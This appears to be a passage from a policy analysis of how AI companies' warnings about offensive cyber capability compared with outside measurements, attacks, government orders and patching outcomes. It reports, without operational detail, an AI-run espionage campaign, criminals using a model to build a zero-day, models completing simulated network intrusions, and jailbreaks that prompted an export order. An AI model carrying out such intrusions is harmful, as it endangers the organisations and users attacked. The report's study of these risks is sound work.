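A cruder way to judge a warning is to count how many later models fell short of high cyber capability before one reached it. This works even if the warning gave no probability or deadline, though it still relies on the company's ratings of its models.

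After the November card, OpenAI released two models that it rated below High, GPT-5.2-Codex and the general-purpose GPT-5.2 Thinking, before GPT-5.3-Codex reached that level. Three Google models (Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) have fallen short of the level in Google's alert, and no model is known to have reached it. The Astra notice named the model it was warning about, so this count of models that fell short doesn't apply to it.

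Three Google models in a row fell short of the CCL, but that is weak evidence that the warning was a false alarm. If each new model had a one-in-three chance of reaching the CCL, three in a row would still miss it about 30% of the time (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔). Even with a 63% chance per model, all three would miss about one time in twenty. These calculations treat the models as independent, but each builds on the last, which makes three results even less informative.

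The number of misses also depends on how often a company releases models. OpenAI's misses and its one hit all fell within 79 days, while Google's three misses were spread over about nine months. A developer that releases small updates every month will have more misses than one that makes the same progress in a single yearly release.

### What a reader could have predicted from the scores

A company's warning is more useful if readers couldn't have worked it out from the company's published results. In late December 2025, readers had results from three OpenAI tests that they could extrapolate. The table extends each trend to 5 February 2026, the day of the first High rating, using a straight line for every test except the first.

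| Test | Published trend | Extended to 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag | 27% in August, 76% in November | About 94% | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| CVE-Bench | 80% in November, 87% in December | About 98% | 90% |
| Cyber range, the 11 scenarios of December | 9 passed, then 8 | About 6 | 10 |

Extending the capture-the-flag score in a straight line would take it past 100%, so the table uses odds. The score rose from 27% (odds of 0.37 to 1) to 76% (about 3.2 to 1) in a little over three months, which multiplied the odds by roughly 8.6. At the same pace, the odds would reach about 16 to 1, or a score of 94%, by 5 February.

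The three tests supported different forecasts. OpenAI required strong results on all three for a High rating, so extrapolating the cyber range score would have suggested that the next model would fall short of High. Extrapolating only the capture-the-flag score, as OpenAI's December post encouraged, would have suggested that a model would reach High at about the time one did. Neither forecast would have been reliable, because each test had only two data points.

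OpenAI's forecast did better than this mechanical reading, perhaps because the company knew about models still in training. Irregular's results would not have helped the reader either, because Irregular found GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" to its predecessor. Irregular described the High rating as a "conservative deployment posture".

A reader who extrapolated from Google's scores would have been wrong for a different reason. The company changed its tests and its definition along the way.

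Extending past trends has worked well elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum describes researchers who, in early 2025, extended the trend in scores on a software engineering test. They predicted that scores would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026, which was largely right. The Forum argues from this that recent models follow long-term trends and are not a sudden jump. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so the forecast could not have been too low by more than 13 points, and a measure without a ceiling would be a harder test of this method.

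### What the UK's AI Security Institute measured

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, which does not sell models, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems, the latest from October 2025. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about 50% of the time, compared with just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years' experience.

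AISI also estimates the length of the longest cyber tasks that models can reliably complete, measured by the time human experts need for them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Leaving out any one model still gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported a similar result from Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, which worked with ten professional security experts and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

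These figures support OpenAI's warnings of late 2025. Outside measures also showed capability growing quickly, so the growth was not a result of OpenAI's choice of tests.

The same trends would not have predicted Mythos Preview's results. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Six months of growth would bring that to 27 minutes at the slower rate and 39 minutes at the faster one. Under the same limit on how much text it could process, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each of eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time.

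Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI timed few human experts on them. Sonnet 4.5 also may not have been the best model of its time. But even a starting point three times as high would have given a forecast of about two hours. AISI concluded that both models had substantially exceeded its trends, but that it was too early to tell whether a faster trend had begun. At least for these two models, exceeding the trends by that much is hard to reconcile with the Forum's view that there was no sudden jump.

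Results on AISI's cyber ranges also rose. A later version of Mythos Preview did better than the one AISI had tested first. It completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The ranges had no defenders, and the model began with access to the network. This improvement would not show up in a count of public releases, because it came between two versions of the same model.

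When a model crosses a threshold also depends on the computing budget used to test it. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computing budget added roughly the same amount of progress, and AISI saw no plateau. If two developers have equally capable models, the one with the smaller testing budget will therefore tend to report reaching a threshold later.

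### Real attacks

On 11 May 2026 Google reported that a criminal group had used AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) called this the first confirmed case. The exploit was a Python program that got around two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The group planned to use it against many targets at once.

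The attack seems to have failed partly because the criminals made mistakes using the exploit. Google also alerted the tool's developer, which fixed the flaw. O'Brien (2026), in *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI*, reported that Google had found evidence that a language model discovered the flaw. Google did not name the model but thought it was probably neither Gemini nor Mythos.

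If Google is right, the criminals didn't need the model that Anthropic was withholding, because another model, perhaps one that anyone could use, was already good enough to find a serious flaw. However, one flaw in one tool is far below the "severe scale" in Google's framework, and people still planned the campaign.

The spying campaign, in which Claude did most of the work, was an earlier and much more automated case. Anthropic published its report on the campaign five days before OpenAI's first warning. By the looser definition in OpenAI's December post, Claude had arguably reached High capability before OpenAI forecast that its own models would.

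### Whether the companies were ahead of the outside evidence

OpenAI gave its first High rating 84 days after Anthropic's report on the spying campaign, which provided the first good evidence that AI could run much of an attack. Google's report on the first confirmed case in which criminals had an AI-built zero-day came 95 days after the rating. This timing is reasonable for a precautionary rating.

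Whether a model gets a high cyber rating depends heavily on its developer's rules. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day, and Lyptus found that both succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours. OpenAI treated its model as High in cyber capability, but Anthropic's rules had no cyber level to assign.

OpenAI was quick to rate its own model Critical, publishing the Astra notice within days of its first worrying results. But the rating came late as a warning about AI in general. Anthropic had announced a model with many of the same abilities 122 days before the notice, and AISI had already tested that model on long attacks. Anthropic's announcement and AISI's tests were therefore a better guide than OpenAI's ratings to when AI would reach this level.

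Anthropic disclosed Mythos's cyber capability before trend estimates or known attacks had suggested that a model would be that strong by April. This was early disclosure rather than a forecast, because the model was already finished. Google had still not declared its CCL reached in February 2026. Its May report does not show that it should have, because the CCL concerns Google's models and the criminals in the report probably used another company's.

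### Incentives to warn early, late or vaguely

The best argument for warning early is that repairs take far longer than the lead times in the table. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, told O'Brien that "untold trillions of lines" of code are at risk and that securing them could take years. Ball is optimistic about the long run but expects a transition during which "the world might actually be more dangerous". If he is right, 27 or even 79 days is enough time to find extra staff and install updates quickly, but not to replace old systems.

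Companies also have selfish reasons to warn early. A warning can advertise a model's power, as critics said of Mythos, and a company risks little by issuing one if it never has to say when the predicted capability will arrive. But readers may stop listening, and Security Boulevard's reaction suggests that this had begun by December 2025, before any OpenAI model had received a High rating in cyber.

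Companies can justify waiting to issue a warning because early test results are often wrong or ambiguous. Irregular's November result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contradicted OpenAI's, and a company that announced every alarming score would often have to retract its announcements. But delay also benefits a company commercially. OpenAI began GPT-5.6 as a limited preview because the US government asked it to after seeing the models' capabilities. A developer that expects such requests has a reason to say less about its next model until the safeguards are ready. Demanding duties attached to thresholds can also discourage disclosure, as Anthropic argued about its old policy.

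The companies could have published probabilities without being certain of a date. They can hardly be blamed for that uncertainty, since AISI, which has two years of data and no product to protect, wrote that its evidence does not show "when AI will reach any particular capability threshold". But the companies know more than AISI about what they are training and when they plan to release it. They more likely left out the numbers because nobody requires them, and because a company that publishes a 70% forecast can be embarrassed by it later.

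## What others did with the advance notice

Hardly anyone outside the three companies seems to have acted publicly on a forecast alone. The clearest preparations came after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, when the model existed but the public couldn't use it. Large software companies with early access used it to repair their products, and cyber agencies told organisations to prepare for a surge of updates. The toughest government measure, an order that took two Anthropic models offline, was a response to a release.

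### Governments and the Mythos announcement

| Date in 2026 | Response | What had just happened | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early May | British and Australian advice on updates and AI attacks | Mythos announcement; GPT-5.5 | About five weeks before the public could buy a Mythos-class model |
| 2 June | US executive order on early government access | Mythos announcement | 7 days before that release |
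| 12 June | US export-control order against Anthropic | Release of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 3 days after the release |
| July | AI Kill Switch Act introduced in Congress | Hugging Face breach | Before the Astra notice |
| 4 September | Thai advice to prepare for Astra | Critical rating and release of Astra | 1 day after the release |

OpenAI's warnings of late 2025 seem to have made little impression on policymakers. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June, Meserole (2026) said that policymakers' awareness of the trend in cyber capabilities had been "relatively low" and argued that the latest capabilities "should not have come as a surprise". Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have an interest in saying that these capabilities were foreseeable. But even a policymaker who had read every warning would not have known when to act, because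 the companies gave no dates or probabilities.

Governments may have done more in private. Developers have voluntary channels with CAISI, the US body that tested GPT-5.3-Codex early. Outsiders can't see what officials learned that way or whether they passed it on.

Britain responded to Mythos within weeks. Its top cyber official argued at the CyberUK conference that such tools could be good for security overall, according to *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'*. The article also noted that Britain relies on companies like Anthropic for access and has no say in how they release their models.

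In early May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to overhaul how they install software updates or risk being overwhelmed, according to iTnews' *UK Cyber Security Agency Warns of AI-Driven 'Patch Wave'* (2026). Organisations can act on this advice without knowing which flaws AI will find. A hospital that takes two months to approve an update, for example, can shorten the process before the urgent updates arrive.

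This is the best example of a government turning advance notice into something people could use, but Mythos may not have been the only cause. Australia's cyber agency, which gave similar warnings, named GPT-5.5 as well as Claude, and OpenAI had published the GPT-5.5 system card on 23 April. The agencies were therefore responding partly to models that already existed outside Anthropic's programme.

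#### The executive order of 2 June

The US government responded mainly with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop benchmarks for deciding which models it covers. They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

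Officials would get early access before even a restricted release. If the framework had applied to Mythos Preview, they could have begun testing it around 8 March, a month before Anthropic's partners were announced. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that an earlier draft of the order asked for up to 90 days. The benchmarking process is classified, and officials had 60 days to set it up.

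The law firm article on Mondaq (2026) identified the emergence of highly capable models as the catalyst for the order, a marked change for an administration that had resisted AI regulation. The order came 56 days after the Mythos announcement. But A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) described months of debate inside the administration. That debate may have begun before April, so the 2025 warnings could have contributed to it.

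The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). By mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). A ban on sharing would matter a great deal to Britain, which depends on access to the models.

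The secrecy makes it hard to judge whether early access helps anyone except the agencies that receive it. Officials could use 30 days to warn power companies or hospitals, or only to decide whether to object to the release.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring them. The order was an "Is-Informed Letter", which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company. It applied to any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

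Anthropic disabled both models. To keep them running for Americans alone, it would have had to establish the nationality of everyone who used them.

The government did not publish the order, so what is publicly known about its reasons comes mostly from other sources. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Anthropic said the order cited national security authorities and that officials were worried about reported ways of jailbreaking the models. A Reuters report published by Aaj News as *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) described a broader concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models. The two concerns are related, because a jailbreak would give a foreign service the hacking skills that Anthropic's safeguards were meant to block.

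In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US organisations. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government then lifted the controls and Anthropic restored global access on 1 July. The models had been unavailable to the public for 19 days.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Skipping the review made a quick decision easier, but it also gave the agencies working on cyber defence no formal chance to object. Trusted partners lost access to Mythos 5 for about two weeks, so the order hindered some defenders as well as possible attackers.

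The government knew that Anthropic had a model of this kind 63 days before the company released one to the public. It could have used more of that time to agree on terms for the release. But officials could not have learned from the Mythos announcement how well Fable 5's safeguards would work, and the framework for testing models early was not due until August. They needed access to the finished model and its safeguards, which a public warning does not provide.

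By late June, officials were intervening before a model's general release. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. The intervention came early enough to change who could use the model, but it followed private contact with OpenAI rather than one of the company's public forecasts.

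### Responses to the Astra notice

OpenAI said it published its August notice to be transparent with "the public and the safety and security communities". Neither CISA nor the NCSC appears to have issued public guidance citing the notice in the 27 days before Astra's release.

In *Preparing for Impact* (2026), Thailand's national cyber response team, ThaiCERT, told organisations to prepare and cited the Critical rating. The document is dated 4 September, the day after the release, and responded to OpenAI's confirmed rating and test results. It is evidence that a safety framework's labels can reach a foreign agency, but not that the early notice helped.

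In Congress, the notice added to a campaign that had already begun. Legislators introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, discussed the bill alongside Astra, but Lieu had urged Congress to pass it in a television interview the day before OpenAI's notice. He argued that models were already hacking other companies without permission.

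### What defenders did with early access

Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, produced the most visible preparation. On 22 May, 45 days after the announcement, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Microsoft expected the number of new patches it releases to keep growing for some time. Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before and moved from quarterly to monthly patches, according to The Next Web.

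These companies acted before the public could buy a Mythos-class model, so the notice had some value for them. But they needed the model to find the flaws. A company that had only read the announcement could hire staff or speed up its updates, but it couldn't repair flaws it didn't know about.

#### The count for open-source software

Outsiders can measure repairs best in open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. The company reports flaws to each project's maintainers, and its dashboard shows how many of these flaws they have patched. Its public ledger has an entry for each flaw, with details hidden until the disclosure period ends.

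The table combines figures from Anthropic (2026), a May copy of its dashboard posted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026), and two analyses by the security company VulnCheck: *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026).

| Count | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
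|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, on the dashboard | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Patched, on the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | – | 202 | 217 |
| Reported but not marked fixed in the ledger | – | 2,096 | 4,866 |

VulnCheck said that 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings looked like "a staggering failure", and noted that Anthropic's ledger showed only 15 more fixes than in September. But the number of patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208 over the same period. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared the two counts and found that the ledger listed 217 of the 629 patched flaws as "fixed". The ledger is therefore a poor measure of how quickly maintainers repair flaws, and Anthropic could avoid the confusion by making its two counts agree.

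Even on the more favourable count, patching lagged far behind discovery. The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled from 6% in May to 12% in November, but the number still unpatched roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers patched about three a day between those dates. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no new flaws.

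That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports won't need a repair. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly to maintainers without an independent check, often because the maintainers had asked for every report. Many of these may be wrong, judging by the reports on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 he had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were still awaiting a decision.

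False reports also take time away from real repairs. An article reposted on longform.social quoted Anthropic as saying that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Claude also tends to overrate the severity of flaws. Among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way, according to Garrity.

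Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws. Cornelißen's much smaller project checks every finding and supplies evidence before contacting a maintainer. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Those 15 projects may have been easier to work with, but the result supports the view that a maintainer can do more with a few verified reports than with many unverified ones.

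#### What the figures reveal about lead time

A Mythos-class model went on sale to the public 63 days after the April announcement. By day 45, maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Two months was therefore only enough time to fix a small part of what the model had found in open-source software. Patches protect users only once installed, and Anthropic does not track installation.

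The ledger leaves out much of what early access achieved because, as Cornelißen pointed out, it does not cover flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The public figures don't show whether those repairs protect more people than the open-source ones.

The figures also don't show what would have happened without the programme. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the September ledger before Anthropic reported them, so some would have been fixed anyway. Duplicates rose from two to 1,670, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many were duplicates of its own other findings. This is evidence of poor sorting, whereas VulnCheck took the rise as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic waited to report them.

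Attack figures are also ambiguous. By 9 November, the main public catalogue of software flaws had 93,450 new entries for 2026. VulnCheck could credit 442 of them, about 0.5%, to Anthropic, and found that attackers had exploited only two of those. It treated the low number as evidence against Anthropic's warnings of danger. A successful programme would also lead to few attacks, because defenders found these flaws first and could fix them before publishing the details. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right, and attackers have known about many of the flaws for only a few months.

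Defenders have to deal with the number of exploited flaws, which can also grow while the percentage stays low. If attackers exploited 1% of 50,000 flaws in one year and 1% of 100,000 in the next, the number would double from 500 to 1,000.

To measure how much the advance notice helped, researchers would need to know when defenders installed each fix and when attackers first had a model that could find the flaw. Neither date is public for most flaws. Existing counts show that flaws are fixed slowly, but not how many attacks the notice prevented.

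### How the warnings affected other AI companies

The companies have worked together on cyber thresholds mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 13 February 2026, eight days after OpenAI's first High rating, the forum reported an emerging consensus on two kinds of threshold. One is for models that help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is for systems that carry out whole attacks without human help.

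The members still apply these ideas quite differently, and a model could reach Amazon's threshold without reaching either of two that Meta uses. A model reaches Amazon's if it would let a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. One of Meta's thresholds is an automated break-in to a fully patched corporate network, and another is the exploitation of critical zero-days before defenders can find and patch them.

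The Forum also found two gaps that make warnings harder to compare. The frameworks generally don't address the help models could give highly skilled attackers, who may be able to cause the most harm. Companies also haven't agreed on what counts as a well-protected target, a problem that also made OpenAI's and Irregular's results for Astra hard to reconcile in September.

Members also have a private agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and concerning capabilities. The agreement could let one company warn its rivals without telling attackers, but outsiders can't check whether anyone has used it that way. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what competitors may share under antitrust and export-control law, which suggests that legal uncertainty may limit what members share.

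There is little evidence that one company's warning changed another's threshold. Anthropic had no cyber threshold when OpenAI issued its first High rating, and still had none in July, despite the Forum's reported consensus. Google revised its framework ten days after the Mythos announcement and raised the recommended protection for models at its cyber level. Such a revision probably takes longer than ten days to prepare, so Mythos is unlikely to have been the main cause.

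Rivals may have had more influence on release plans. About a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI expanded Trusted Access for Cyber and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders. The timing suggests competition, but OpenAI had promised trusted access in December and opened it in February, so the company may only have carried out an existing plan sooner.

Astra led to a more explicit joint effort. On 1 September OpenAI said it was working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks. If companies adopt it, one developer could tell another how serious a failure is without explaining its own scale. The system would also help governments, since the order of 12 June apparently resulted from a dispute about jailbreaks.

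### What practitioners could act on

Security professionals mostly accepted that AI was getting better at finding flaws, but many doubted that the announcements were informative. Security Boulevard had dismissed OpenAI's December warning as unsurprising. Garrity was struck by how little evidence accompanied the launch of Glasswing, and wondered whether it was mainly a marketing campaign. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen noted, so it has its own reasons to want attention. But its demand for evidence was fair, because a security team can't decide which system to repair from a claim that a model has found thousands of serious flaws.

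Some of the criticism used unfair comparisons. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) compared 23,019 findings with 75 patches. But most of those findings were unconfirmed, and the 75 patches were for high- or critical-severity flaws, of which Anthropic had reported 530. About 14% of those reported flaws had been patched, which is low but well above the 0.3% implied by the commenter's figures.

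The companies gave broader advice in an open letter on 27 August, between the Astra notice and Astra's release. They told every organisation to fix its "highest-risk weaknesses" and demand better security from its suppliers, according to the summary in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*. Security teams have heard this advice for years, and a small water company may lack the staff to follow it however much notice it gets. The letter's more useful request was for AI companies to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents, along with funding, training and direct help.

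Since 26 October, Stenberg's project, curl, has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was receiving so many. Its maintainers no longer have to handle these reports in secret, but attackers can read about the flaws before anyone has fixed them.
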